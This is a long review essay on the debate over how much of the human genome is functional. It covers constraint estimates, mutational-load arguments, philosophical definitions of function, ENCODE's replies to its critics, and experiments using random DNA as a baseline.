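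An extrapolation published in 2011, which used an earlier version of the method, estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the human genome is functional. Rands and colleagues found that poorly aligned sequence had inflated that estimate. Their own figure of 8.2 percent assumes that the total amount of functional sequence stays constant and that all elements of a class turn over at the same rate. They also could not rule out that their method overstates turnover, which would make that figure too high. The confidence interval does not account for these weaknesses.

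The Zoonomia project supplied many more species, with an alignment of 240 placental mammals from more than 80 percent of mammalian families (*A comparative genomics multitool for scientific discovery and conservation*). Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reviews the two papers that used the alignment to measure constraint. In one, Christmas and colleagues estimated that at least 11.6 percent of the human genome, 332 million bases, has been under constraint during mammalian evolution. Ponting, one of the four researchers behind the 8.2 percent estimate, notes that the new figure is a third higher. Ponting adds that the project's methods ignored known variation in the mutation rate along chromosomes, so some of the excess may reflect DNA that mutates less.

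A second Zoonomia figure is much lower. In *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, Sullivan and colleagues identified 101 million individual constrained bases, 3.5 percent of the genome, at a false discovery rate of 5 percent. This is lower than 11.6 percent mostly because researchers can estimate the total from the overall shortage of changes without being able to identify every constrained base.

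The estimates from 2011 to 2023 range from about 7 to 15 percent, all far below ENCODE's 80 percent. They have not converged, and the latest is higher than the one before it.

Part of the gap between the estimates arises because ENCODE counted whole elements, while constraint estimates count bases. An open site of 300 bases, 20 of which matter, adds 300 to ENCODE's total and 20 to the constraint total. Rands and colleagues found that 19.3 percent of the sequence in transcription-factor binding regions was constrained. A defender of widespread function can fairly say that a region works as a whole even if most of its bases are free to change. But most of the DNA in the region is then interchangeable, and anyone who counts all 300 bases as functional needs another reason to do so.

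### Does functional DNA change too fast to see?

Defenders of widespread function answered that conservation is a poor guide to function. The Finch and Pea's *So I take it you aren't happy with ENCODE…* (2013) accepted that ENCODE had been wrong to equate activity with function, but accused Graur and colleagues of making a similar mistake by equating function with conservation. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, went further and defended the view that most of the genome is functional. They argued that regulatory sequences can vary in structure much more freely than proteins can, and that some of them change because selection favours the change. They also called the measurement circular, because researchers judge conservation against old transposable elements, which are assumed to be useless, and then find that DNA resembling transposable elements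 is useless.

The point about regulatory DNA is largely right. Rands and colleagues found turnover, and the ENCODE pilot had already offered it as one explanation for its unconstrained elements. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports regulatory elements constrained specifically in primates, and human populations carry fewer variants in them than expected. These elements are functional, but a comparison across all mammals would miss them. Ponting expects such lineage-specific sequence to make up about half of all constrained DNA.

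That concession also limits what one can infer from the Zoonomia finding that 88 percent of 15.6 million transcription factor binding sites showed no conservation across mammals. Ponting concludes that binding only rarely regulates transcription. Some of those sites could have evolved recently and still be useful, so 88 percent is better read as an upper bound on the share of sites that are useless than as an estimate of it.

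Turnover doesn't justify the 80 percent figure, however, because the 8.2 percent estimate already includes it. Allowing for lineage-specific function raised Rands and colleagues' estimate from the 2.2 percent that humans share with mice to 8.2 percent. For the remaining 70 percent of the genome to be functional, it would have to turn over too fast for any of their 16 comparisons to detect. Mutations in it would also have to be harmful to people now, so living people would show a shortage of genetic variation across most of the genome.

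The charge of circularity is partly justified against methods that compare everything with dead transposable elements. Rands and colleagues, however, used these elements mainly to measure how far species had diverged, and took their curve for neutral DNA from the spacing of insertions and deletions in the alignments. They also measured divergence using synonymous sites, the positions in a gene where a change leaves the protein the same, and got similar values. The baseline would be badly wrong only if dead transposable elements and synonymous sites were under selection of about the same strength, and nobody has shown that.

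DNA could be useful without visible constraint in two other ways. One is by having an effect too small for selection to act on. Such an effect could exist today, but by the television argument it would not last, since nothing would stop mutations from destroying it. The other is by serving as bulk, a role that Palazzo and Gregory allowed for and that Graur and colleagues classed as "indifferent" DNA. Doolittle and Brunet give setting the size of the nucleus as an example, but observe that ENCODE's investigators had instead described most of the genome as carrying information that controls genes.

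### The mutational load

The critics also relied on Ohno's argument from harmful mutations, which does not require comparing species. Palazzo and Gregory used it to reach their upper limit of 10 percent. Eddy told Scientific American that the genome is a "glorious mess" and that mathematical models of evolution imply that at least 85 to 90 percent of it is not critical to human health.

The central formula takes a few steps to derive. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per birth, and suppose that each lowers its carrier's fitness by a small fraction t. Selection then takes about 1/t generations to remove a mutation, so the average person carries U/t of them, most of them inherited. If the mutations act independently, a person with k of them has fitness (1 − t)^k compared with someone who has none. The number k varies from person to person according to a Poisson distribution,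 the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. The average of (1 − t)^k over that distribution is e^(−t × U/t), and t cancels:

mean fitness = e^(−U).

The mutational load is the loss of average fitness caused by harmful mutations. It depends on the number of new harmful mutations per birth, U, but not on how harmful each one is, because strongly harmful mutations do more damage but disappear quickly, whereas mild ones do less damage to more people. Average fitness falls to e^(−U). If fitness is the chance of surviving to reproduce, a population needs 1 ÷ e^(−U), or e^U, births per adult to keep its size. One new harmful mutation per birth therefore requires 2.7 births per adult, or more than five per couple.

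Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, turned this into a limit on function. The equation is

mean fitness = (1 − 2μ)ⁿ,

where μ is the rate of harmful mutations per functional base per generation and n the number of functional bases. This is very nearly e^(−2μn), so 2μn plays the part of U. Graur took the following values:

- The human genome, counting both copies, has 6.114 billion bases.
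- Recent estimates of the mutation rate run from 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per base per generation.
- The share of mutations in functional DNA that do harm lies between 4 percent, if only those that cut a protein short count, and 76 percent, if every change to a protein counts. The best empirical value is about 40 percent.
- A population can sustain at most 2 births per adult, or four per couple. Historical replacement levels reached about 1.75 per adult.

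The lowest mutation rate and the lowest share of harmful mutations give μ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 15 percent of the genome is functional, n is 917 million, 2μn is 0.73, and the population needs 2.1 births per adult, just over the maximum. If 80 percent is functional, the population needs 51 births per adult. Every couple would have to produce 102 children, of whom 100 would die or fail to reproduce. Graur therefore set the upper limit at 15 percent. He was still sarcastic in 2017, crediting the idea of a fully functional genome to "creationists such as Francis Collins", a geneticist who accepts evolution and was then director of the US National Institutes of Health.

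The 15 percent limit depends on choosing the most generous value for every input. With the empirical estimate that 40 percent of mutations in functional regions are harmful, and the lowest mutation rate, a genome only 5 percent functional requires 12 births per adult. Graur noticed the problem and wrote that if more than 20 percent of mutations in functional regions were harmful, the limit would fall below 2 percent, "which is clearly false". He concluded that the harmful share must be small. It is just as reasonable to conclude that something is wrong with the model. At 2.1 harmful mutations per generation, the lowest estimate that Palazzo and Gregory cite, the formula gives a requirement of about 16 children per couple. At 10, the highest, the requirement is about 44,000. Humans have survived without having families that large.

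Graur also assumed that mutations act independently. If harmful mutations made each other's effects worse, selection would remove many of them at once through a few badly affected people, and the load would be lighter. Graur cites a search of more than 24 million pairs of genome positions in about 16,000 African Americans that found one suspected interaction. Sohail and colleagues reported signs of this compounding effect among mutations that disable genes. Graur replied that these were only about 3 percent of the mutations in the sample, and that the much more common changes to single amino acids showed the opposite pattern.

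### The 2020 reply

The original abstract of Graur's *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2017) set the limit at 25 percent. Kever publicised that figure for the University of Houston in *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, with 10 to 15 percent as the likely range. Benjamin Galeota-Sprung and Paul Sniegowski then found that a 2 was missing from Graur's equation. Graur thanked them in the *Corrigendum* (2019) and recalculated the limit as 15 percent.

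The next year the two published a longer objection with Warren Ewens. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) argues that Graur had also miscounted n. The formula has a factor of 2 because each person has two copies of every site, so n should be the number of sites in one copy of the genome, half of what Graur used. The two corrections cancel, so the formula again gives Graur's original figure of 1.8 births per adult if 25 percent of the genome is functional.

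Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object mainly that the load formula compares everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived. They take a harmful mutation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per functional site and a selection coefficient s of 0.01, meaning that two copies of a mutation lower fitness by 1 percent. If 5 percent of the genome is functional, the average person then carries about 320 harmful mutations. The probability of carrying none is e^(−320), too small for such a person to appear in any population that could exist.

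They replaced this imaginary person with the fittest one likely to occur. The number of harmful mutations varies around its average with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average, here about 18. In a population of a billion, the luckiest person should be about five standard deviations below the average, with roughly 230 mutations instead of 320. The fitness of that person, relative to a population average of 1, is approximately

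e^(5√(nus)),

where n is the number of functional sites and u the harmful mutation rate. The table shows what this implies, and the last column gives the old comparison for contrast.

| Functional share of genome | Fittest likely person, s = 0.001 | Fittest likely person, s = 0.01 | Person with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.56 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.88 | 24.45 |
| 25% | 1.37 | 2.72 | 3,000 |
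| 50% | 1.56 | 4.11 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 1.88 | 7.39 | 79 trillion |

A population whose fittest member leaves four times the average number of offspring is not absurd. If this is the right comparison, mutational load does not rule out a genome that is half functional, or much more. The answer also depends on s, which the older formula left out. The expression contains the product of n and s, so an average s of 0.1 would give the 7.39 in the bottom row with only 10 percent of the genome functional. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues note that estimates of s are indirect and have large errors, and that s surely differs from site to site. Without better estimates of s, the load argument cannot set a firm limit in either direction.

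This removes one argument from the critics' case, and with it part of Palazzo and Gregory's reasoning for 10 percent functional and Eddy's for 85 to 90 percent junk. It does not support ENCODE's figure of 80 percent. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on the true functional share and say that it may be quite low, as comparisons between species suggest. They also call many of the criticisms of the 80 percent claim well founded, including Graur's 2013 paper.

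## 2013 to 2015: two meanings of function, and the consortium's reply

Constraint estimates count against ENCODE's 80 percent figure only if functional DNA is defined as DNA that selection protects. ENCODE's scientists had not defined it that way, and Birney had argued that selection can miss DNA that matters. The critics therefore had to defend their definition as well as their numbers. Lamm and Veigl point out in *A third way to the selected effect/causal role distinction* that the critics did this with a distinction borrowed from the philosophy of science.

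### The heart's pumping and its thumping

The philosophers Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effect account of function between 1973 and 1991. On this account, the function of a part is the effect for which natural selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants. Doctors find the noise useful, but it is not a function of the heart, since natural selection did not keep hearts for making it.

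Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in 1975. Cummins thought that when biologists give a part a function, they are explaining how a larger system works, and that the part's history is a separate matter. In outline:

part X has function F in system S if X's doing F contributes to some capacity C of S.

On Cummins's account, a claim about function is therefore incomplete until someone names the system and the capacity. The heart's function is to pump if the capacity is the circulation's delivery of oxygen, but to thump if it is the body's production of sounds, an example Cummins discussed. Graur and his colleagues argued in their 2013 paper that the heart's function could also be to add 300 grams to a person's weight. The account allows such answers because researchers choose the capacity, so it relies on them to choose sensibly.

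Any effect that selection favoured must have contributed something to the organism, so a selected effect is also a causal role. But not every causal role is a selected effect. Doolittle and Brunet give the example of the repeated DNA triplets that play a causal role in Huntington's disease, which selection did not keep for causing it.

Suppose an intron of an active gene contains a broken copy of the transposable element Alu. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, so RNA sequencing detects the fragment. The fragment's ancestors had the selected effect of making more copies of themselves, but this served the element rather than its host, and the broken copy can no longer do it. The fragment therefore has no selected-effect function unless the host has since put it to use. It does have a causal-role function in regulating the gene if deleting it changes how much protein the gene yields. If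 deleting it changes nothing about the cell that anyone wants to explain, it has no meaningful causal role, even though the sequencing signal is the same.

A few Alu copies have become useful to their hosts. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, deny that anything can be inferred about the rest from this. They judge function by present usefulness, so a fragment that might one day become useful is still junk.

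### Doolittle's objection

Doolittle's 2013 critique, *Is junk DNA bunk?*, compared deleting DNA to stopping a heart. Stopping a heart also stops its noise, but cardiologists do not call the noise its function (a line that Chemistry World quotes). Similarly, a biologist who deletes a stretch of DNA and sees some effect vanish has found an effect of that DNA, but not necessarily its function.

Critics mainly charged that ENCODE had conflated what DNA does now with why it is there. Calling DNA junk is a claim about why it is there, so ENCODE's measurements of what it does now cannot by themselves refute that claim.

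Doolittle also proposed a thought experiment in which researchers run ENCODE's assays on species with very different genome sizes. If the number of "functional elements" stayed about the same, large genomes would carry a lot of DNA without them, and the human genome would be an exception only if it happened to be just the right size. If the number grew with the genome, the lungfish would have about 300 times as many elements as the pufferfish. It's hard to believe that a lungfish is 300 times more complex, so most of its elements would have to be junk.

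The following year Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, suggested a change of vocabulary. Every stretch of DNA has effects, they wrote, but biologists should say "function" only where selection accounts for the effect. Otherwise they should say "effect", "activity", "consequence" or "role". They described three ways in which DNA can come to have an important effect without selection having shaped it for the organism's benefit:

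- The effect is a by-product of something else that selection favoured, like the thump of the heart.
- Selection acted at a level other than the organism, as it does on transposable elements that copy themselves.
- The effect arose by neutral processes, including chance changes that later became hard to reverse.

"Mere effects" rank below these and have no significant biological consequence. For example, a bacterial enzyme will cut a certain DNA sequence in a test tube. Doolittle and colleagues admit that the boundaries between their categories are negotiable.

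The proposal would have prevented a lot of trouble in 2012, since hardly anybody would have disputed that 80 percent of the genome shows reproducible biochemical activity. But Doolittle and colleagues concede that it will often be difficult or impossible to establish a selected effect, so careful biologists could rarely use the word "function". Another objection is that physiologists can work out what a kidney does without knowing its evolutionary history.

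The selected-effect account also needed refining. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, separate origin functions, which selection gradually built a trait to perform, from maintenance functions, which selection only protects now. Their example is an intron in the bread mould *Neurospora*. In some strains the intron cuts itself out of the RNA unaided. In others a protein happens to bind the intron and hold it in shape. Because of this support, mutations that would otherwise have disabled the intron did no harm, and they accumulated until it could no longer cut itself out without the protein. Selection now protects the binding, although the binding never improved anything. Constraint estimates measure maintenance, so they include such cases and don't show how the DNA first came to be there.

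### Did ENCODE use the causal-role meaning?

Commentators often say that ENCODE chose one respectable meaning of function and its critics chose the other. Doolittle and Brunet wrote that ENCODE adopted the causal-role definition, and Lamm and Veigl also assign one account to each side. If this were right, both sides could have been correct, each in its own sense.

The 2012 definition does not fit Cummins's account of function, which requires a system and a capacity to which the part contributes. "Displays a reproducible biochemical signature" refers to an event at a stretch of DNA, and the definition names neither a system nor a capacity. For a protein's binding site to have a causal role, the binding has to do something for the cell, such as raising the transcription of a nearby gene. The 2012 assays recorded the binding, not whether it had such an effect. Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014)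 set out to defend ENCODE in *Junk or functional DNA?*, but they accept that the 80 percent "cannot strictly speaking be called functional", even on the causal-role account.

Some of the confusion came from the critics. Graur's 2013 paper paraphrased Cummins as holding that a trait has a causal-role function if it performs that function, which leaves out the larger system containing the trait. Germain and colleagues call this an oversimplification. By that definition, anything DNA does is a function, so the paper could jokingly ask why ENCODE had stopped at 80 percent when cells replicate all of their DNA. That is a fair criticism of ENCODE's definition, but Cummins's account can avoid it if we specify what a particular stretch of DNA contributes and to which capacity.

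A defender could reply that everyone knew ENCODE meant the capacity to regulate genes. The consortium later added a similar condition to its definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, its main paper of 2020, counts a biochemical activity only if it has a mechanistic role "in gene or genome regulation". This repairs the definition but requires stronger evidence, because researchers then have to show that the activity plays that role, which nobody had done for most of the 80 percent.

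Doolittle and Brunet suggest asking three questions about any piece of DNA. The first is whether it has a detectable effect beyond its presence, the second is whether that effect now helps the organism survive and reproduce, and the third is whether the DNA is there because past selection favored that effect. They say that ENCODE addressed only the first. Their list omits the causal-role question, which is whether the effect contributes to something the cell or body can do, whether or not that aids reproduction. The 2012 experiments mostly left that question open too.

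### The consortium answers

The consortium's considered reply came in April 2014. *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, by Kellis, Wold and colleagues, compared three ways of finding function. Its signatories included Birney, Green, Gingeras and Stamatoyannopoulos, so several of the people behind the strongest statements of 2012 had signed a much more careful one.

| Approach | What researchers do | What can go wrong |
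|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Alter or delete DNA and look for a change in the cell or organism | Effects may be small or confined to rare cells and conditions, and a backup element can hide the loss |
| Evolutionary | Compare genomes and look for constraint | Alignments fail, binding sites move, and human-specific elements are nearly invisible |
| Biochemical | Map transcription, binding and chromatin in particular cell types | Signals can occur at random or be a consequence of function elsewhere |

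In the consortium's view, no single kind of evidence settles whether a piece of DNA is functional. Researchers have deleted large, highly conserved segments from mice and found no visible harm. GATA1, a protein that certain enhancers in developing red blood cells need, also binds many places where nobody has detected enhancer activity.

Kellis and colleagues' most useful step was to sort biochemical signals by strength, whereas the union rule had counted strong and weak signals alike. RNA covered more than 75 percent of the genome, but for RNA with poly-A tails, whose abundance they could estimate, 70 percent of the coverage came from transcripts present at less than about one copy per cell. Other RNA, about half of the total coverage, was probably rarer still. Regions with stronger signals were generally more conserved, while very rare RNA showed little constraint, as expected if much of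 it were noise. They were confident that DNA with both a strong signal and strong conservation was functional. They could not say how much of the large remainder, which had reproducible but weak signals and was poorly conserved, was functional and how much was noise. They attributed part of the gap between the biochemical and evolutionary estimates to counting whole regions when only a few bases in each bind a protein.

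Three elements near the genes for beta-globin, a part of the protein that carries oxygen in blood, illustrate why the consortium wanted all three kinds of evidence. One is an enhancer with strong binding and strong constraint, which any method would find. Another also works as an enhancer and binds GATA1, but shows almost no constraint across mammals. A third is open to DNase I and fails enhancer tests, so a biologist might dismiss it. Yet proteins that bind there help switch off the fetal form of globin in adults, which happens only in primates and would not show up in a comparison across mammals. These cases show that DNA can matter even if it lacks constraint across mammals or fails enhancer tests. But they come from one of the most heavily studied parts of the genome, so they do not indicate how common such DNA is.

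In the consortium's reply, Kellis and colleagues conceded a good deal. They wrote that biochemical signatures alone are not definitive proof of function. They noted that preventing every stray transcript would be a heavy burden on a cell, so there was no reason to expect all RNA to be functional. They found that a "vast portion" of the genome appeared to be evolving neutrally despite reproducible activity. They gave no figure for the functional share and called the public data "far more important than any interim estimate" of it. Some of this was a return to older language, since *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* had described the goal in 2011 as annotating "candidate" functional elements.

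The consortium still maintained that a lack of conservation does not show a lack of function, and that biologists should not dismiss an active region before testing it genetically. It expected evolutionary estimates to rise, citing methods that gave 12 to 15 percent and studies of human populations that might add another 4 to 11 percent. It also kept the catalogue as a list of places to investigate.

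In a note added to their own article, Doolittle and colleagues objected that the consortium had compared methods for finding function while avoiding the question of what function is. Brunet and Doolittle followed with a letter, and the consortium answered in August with *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014), in which Kellis and colleagues agreed that the distinction between selected effects and causal roles was useful. They wrote that the DNA biochemical methods identify includes elements of both kinds, and that variation in both affects human disease. That is probably true. But the reply leaves out DNA that has neither, the "mere effects", and the argument over junk had been about the size of that group.

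### Other defences

Mattick and Dinger conceded much less. They proposed judging function by how precisely cells transcribe DNA, rather than by conservation. They argued that most of the genome produces RNA in patterns specific to particular cell types and stages of development, and that random noise would not be so orderly. They also cited hundreds of non-coding RNAs with demonstrated functions, including many that direct chromatin-modifying proteins to their targets, and considered this sample large enough to support conclusions about the rest.

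Cell-specific activity is weak evidence of function. Cells differ in which genes they switch on and which chromatin they open, so useless DNA will also produce cell-specific signals. For example, a dead Alu copy in an intron of a gene expressed in liver but not brain will consistently appear in liver RNA and be missing from brain RNA. The hundreds of validated RNAs are also a poor sample, because researchers tend to test the ones that already look interesting. Mattick and Dinger also held that non-coding DNA increases with developmental complexity. They said only a complex organism with unusually little non-coding DNA could refute this, and they knew of none. The pufferfish seems a reasonable candidate, since it has a small genome but roughly as many protein-coding genes as a human.

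Germain and colleagues offered a better defence, based on ENCODE's aim of helping medicine. Natural selection favours variants that help people reproduce, but medicine has wider concerns. A variant that raises the risk of a disease of old age may escape selection entirely, and so may one that changes a person's response to a drug our ancestors never took. A search restricted to conserved DNA would miss such variants, though doctors would want to know about them.

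Germain and colleagues describe research with ENCODE as a two-step process in which biologists first record an activity and later ask what it contributes to something they want to explain. For example, biologists can find that the protein made from the gene SF3B1 binds RNA and certain other proteins before they know that it helps to cut introns out of transcripts, and the binding is a strong hint of that role. Graur and colleagues had mocked ENCODE for narrowing a search of 3.5 billion bases to 2.7 billion. Germain and colleagues answer that the catalogue also records what kind of activity occurs at each place, which suggests what to test there. A laboratory with a hundred variants linked to a disease can start with those in likely enhancers.

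That is a strong argument for having the catalogue, but much weaker support for the 80 percent figure. Germain and colleagues read ENCODE as claiming that 80 percent of the genome is "very likely" to play some causal role relevant to biomedicine, but they do not endorse the claim beyond calling it "not implausible". *A defense of ENCODE?* (2015), a biologist's blog reply, accepts that DNA relevant to health but invisible to selection might even be very common, yet concludes that the argument fails for ENCODE. The existence of such DNA does not show that it fills most of the genome. The GATA1 sites that do nothing detectable suggest caution about "very likely".

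Lamm and Veigl reject an assumption they see on both sides of the debate, that what DNA does now and how it evolved are separate matters. They contrast this with the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, a movement in biology that gives development and environment a larger part in evolution. Its supporters think that some changes in gene regulation can pass to offspring and may even lead to changes in DNA sequence, so present activity could influence later evolution. Transposable elements are a natural test case because they can become active when an organism is under stress. If present activity does influence evolution in this way, the line between the two accounts of function is less sharp than Doolittle makes it. Evidence would still be needed that a particular dead fragment takes part in any such process, and Lamm and Veigl themselves say that ENCODE identified its 80 percent only as potentially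 functional.

Guttinger and Love, in *modENCODE and the Elaboration of Functional Genomic Methodology*, think philosophers and critics expected too much from definitions. They argue that neither definition of function helps a biologist find where in three billion bases one part ends and the next begins, or decide which experiment to run. Researchers never measure function directly. They measure proxies such as conservation, binding or the effect of a deletion, and each of these can mislead. Guttinger and Love are right about laboratory practice, but when someone reports a result, the definition still determines which proxies can support the claim. A binding assay, for example, is a reasonable proxy for the presence of a regulatory element but a poor one for a history of selection.

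### What was verbal and what was not

Both sides accepted that ENCODE's assays had marked about 80 percent of the genome and that comparisons between species found constraint in a much smaller part. They disagreed about whether the word "functional" should apply to the 80 percent, which mattered because of what newspapers and the public took the word to mean.

Even the critics used their terms differently. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo count DNA that matters only as bulk or spacing as functional, and call it "indifferent" DNA. Doolittle wrote that believers in junk had generally still considered such DNA junk, because its sequence carries no information. People using these two definitions would report different amounts of junk in the same genome even if they agreed on all the facts.

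Germain and colleagues object that the onion test and Doolittle's lungfish show only that one could build a similar organism with less DNA. If a private company did the same work as a public one with half the staff, it would not follow that half of the public employees do nothing, and dismissing them overnight might cripple the public company. This is a good objection to treating DNA that is unnecessary in principle as useless in fact, but it leaves open whether an actual organism could lose its surplus DNA without reorganising itself.

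In 2004, Marcelo Nobrega and colleagues deleted about 2.4 million bases of gene-poor DNA from mice. Mice missing both copies matched their normal littermates in form, growth, fertility and lifespan. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo conclude that the missing DNA was junk. Kellis and colleagues' warnings about small effects and laboratory conditions apply here too. The deletions also removed only about a thousandth of the mouse genome, from regions chosen for their lack of genes.

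The factual disagreement was therefore about how much of the active DNA makes any difference to a cell or a person, including differences too small or too late in life for selection to act on. Better definitions could not answer that, and more maps of the same kind could not either, at least until someone ran the assays on random sequence, as Eddy had proposed.

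## 2012 to 2026: measuring what random DNA does

In September 2012, the month of ENCODE's announcement, Eddy proposed that someone synthesise a chromosome of a hundred million random bases, "do an ENCODE project on that DNA", and take bets beforehand on whether cells would transcribe it, proteins would bind it and chromatin marks would appear on it. A comment under Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) records the proposal. Selection has never acted on such a sequence, so any activity in it would be accidental. Measuring that activity would give ENCODE's assays a random baseline, which the consortium's published coverage figures lacked.

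Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, explain what each possible result would mean. If cells transcribe random DNA as much as their own, transcription is not evidence of function. This would not show that the genome is junk, since a useful transcript may look like an accidental one. If cells transcribe random DNA less, something other than noise must explain the difference. Selection is the obvious candidate, but there are others.

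The comparison can be put as a number:

excess = 1 − (activity of random DNA ÷ activity of native DNA).

Native DNA is the cell's own sequence, and both activities are measured per base. An excess of 0 means chance could account for all the native activity, and an excess of 0.75 means chance could account for a quarter of it.

In 2012, nobody could build anything close to a hundred million bases of random DNA. Researchers have instead used short random sequences, a human gene written backwards, computer predictions and DNA from a plant.

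### Short sequences beside a gene

The day after the announcement, Michael White complained in *ENCODE Media FAIL (or, Where’s the Null Hypothesis?)* (The Finch and Pea, 2012) that ENCODE's scientists had never said what they expected nonfunctional DNA to look like. He expected it to be active. Histones, for example, can bind many different sequences, so in a large genome many stretches will, by chance, consistently hold them in a fixed position.

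The following year White and colleagues (2013), in *Massively parallel in vivo enhancer assay*, tested this in the retinas of living mice. They studied Crx, a transcription factor of the light-sensing cells, by comparing 1,300 sequences that it binds in the genome with 3,000 controls. Each sequence was 84 bases long, according to *A massively parallel reporter assay reveals context-dependent activity of homeodomain binding sites*, a later paper from the same laboratory. The controls included scrambled sequences and genomic sequences that contain good Crx motifs but that Crx does not bind. The researchers put each sequence next to a reporter gene, which serves only to show how strongly a cell transcribes it, and added a short tag to tell the thousands of reporters apart.

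Most of the 1,300 scrambled sequences changed the reporter's output. The Finch and Pea's *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013) shows that the effects ranged widely and that individual scrambled sequences had distinct, reproducible effects. If any reproducible effect were accepted as a sign of function, most of these sequences would have counted as functional. White's group instead compared classes of genomic DNA with the full range of scrambled results to see which classes differed.

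The bound sequences behaved differently from scrambled DNA, but the unbound ones behaved much like it, although they had many Crx motifs and the scrambled DNA had very few. White (2013), in *Finding function in the genome part 2*, points out that without the scrambled controls the unbound sequences would have seemed functional too, only somewhat less so than the bound ones. High local GC content (the share of bases that are G or C) distinguished bound from unbound motifs across the genome.

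The experiment measured only whether random DNA can alter transcription that something else has begun, because the sequences sat next to a promoter, the stretch where transcription of a gene starts. The sequences were also on small circles of DNA outside the chromosomes, so the experiment left out any effect of the surrounding chromosome.

Galupa, Alvarez-Canales and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancer architecture and chromatin accessibility constrain phenotypic space during Drosophila development*, removed the second limitation by inserting random sequences of about 180 bases into a fixed site in the fruit fly genome. They made 56 fly lines, each with a different sequence, and in 86 percent of them reporter expression changed in at least some cells or at some stage of development. None of the sequences drove expression in the early embryo, so the same DNA can look inert or active depending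 on the stage tested.

Chance matches to motifs explain much of this. Motifs are a few bases long and tolerate variation, so even a short random sequence will contain several. Every random sequence with a motif for the GATA family of transcription factors was active, as were 80 percent of those with a motif for the factor Grainyhead, but only 14 percent of those with a motif for Ultrabithorax.

### Random DNA in yeast

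Two groups used yeast, which is easier to engineer than flies or mice, to test whether random DNA can start transcription by itself. In *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) built more than 100,000 strains. Each strain had a different random 120-base sequence, followed by a tag, at the same place in its genome. They measured how well each sequence worked as a promoter by dividing the amount of RNA from its tag by the amount of the tag's DNA.

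Sixty-three percent of the sequences drove significant transcription in a rich growth medium, and 41 percent did in a minimal medium. Most were weak. In the rich medium, nine-tenths of them were weaker than the 21st percentile of yeast's own promoters, and about one in 4,000 was significantly stronger than the median yeast gene.

Xu and colleagues then compared these strengths with transcription between yeast's genes. After they excluded regions next to very active genes, only 1 percent of the intergenic DNA in the rich medium, and 5 percent in the minimal one, had more transcription than chance promoters could explain. They concluded that very little intergenic transcription in yeast is functional. That goes slightly further than the comparison allows, because chance could also explain the level of a useful RNA that cells make in small amounts. But the comparison removes any reason to infer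 function from the transcription alone.

In *Functional analysis of a random-sequence chromosome*, Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023) used a single longer sequence of 18,000 computer-generated random bases, which they assembled in yeast as part of a small circular chromosome. Yeast transcribed the random DNA in both directions with almost no gaps, and the amount of RNA was about the same as from a typical gene. Measurements of newly made RNA showed that yeast produced RNA from the random DNA about three times as fast as ordinary messenger RNA and also broke it down faster.

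Gvozdenov and colleagues define biological noise as reproducible events that result from the imperfection of a process. In their data, RNA levels along the random DNA correlated at 0.94 between repeated experiments, compared with 0.99 for the native genome. This bears directly on ENCODE, because a threshold for reproducibility would not remove such noise.

The random DNA was also much more active than the DNA between yeast's own genes, so the formula for excess gives a negative number there. Gvozdenov and colleagues infer that yeast suppresses noise in those regions, which means that a native sequence can be quiet because of selection. Since selection can lower activity below the random baseline, subtracting that baseline doesn't give the functional share.

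### A human gene written backwards

Yeast is a poor guide to humans because its genes lie about 400 bases apart, while human genes lie about 100,000 bases apart. Camellato, Brosh and colleagues therefore put the same large piece of DNA into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells (*Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, 2024).

They reversed the order of 100,667 bases around the human gene *HPRT1* and used the forward version as a control. Reversal destroys the gene and its regulatory elements but keeps the overall composition, the runs of repeated bases and the spacing of repeats. (Reversal gives a new molecule because it doesn't swap each base for its partner, as reading the opposite strand backwards does.)

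In yeast, both versions were active throughout, with open chromatin, the H3K4me3 mark and RNA. Transcription start sites were about three times as dense as in yeast's own genome. To test whether these accidental start sites could drive a gene, the researchers chose eight, four in each version, and inserted a gene next to each one that the yeast needed to grow without the nutrient histidine. All eight strains grew without it.

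Mouse cells transcribed the forward version as they would a normal gene, and its product replaced that of the missing mouse gene. The researchers inserted the reversed version at two places, and at neither did they find open chromatin, marks of activity or RNA polymerase, the enzyme that transcribes genes. RNA sequencing of the reversed version gave zero to four reads, fewer than the 10 to 30 typical of gene-free stretches of the mouse genome of the same length. Software had predicted thousands of transcription factor binding sites in the reversed DNA, so chance motifs alone were not enough to make it active.

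Reversing the locus also raised its number of CG pairs from 1,202 to 4,499. In mammalian DNA a C followed by a G is rare, while a G followed by a C is common, and reading backwards turns each kind of pair into the other (GGCA becomes ACGG). Dense CG pairs attract the proteins that deposit H3K27me3, the silencing mark, which appeared on the reversed DNA, mainly towards its two ends. To test whether the DNA was silent only because of this mark, Camellato and colleagues built a third version with every CG pair removed. The mark disappeared, but the DNA was still silent.

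ENCODE's 2012 definition also counted silencing marks, so parts of a backwards human gene that the cell never transcribed would probably have qualified as functional elements.

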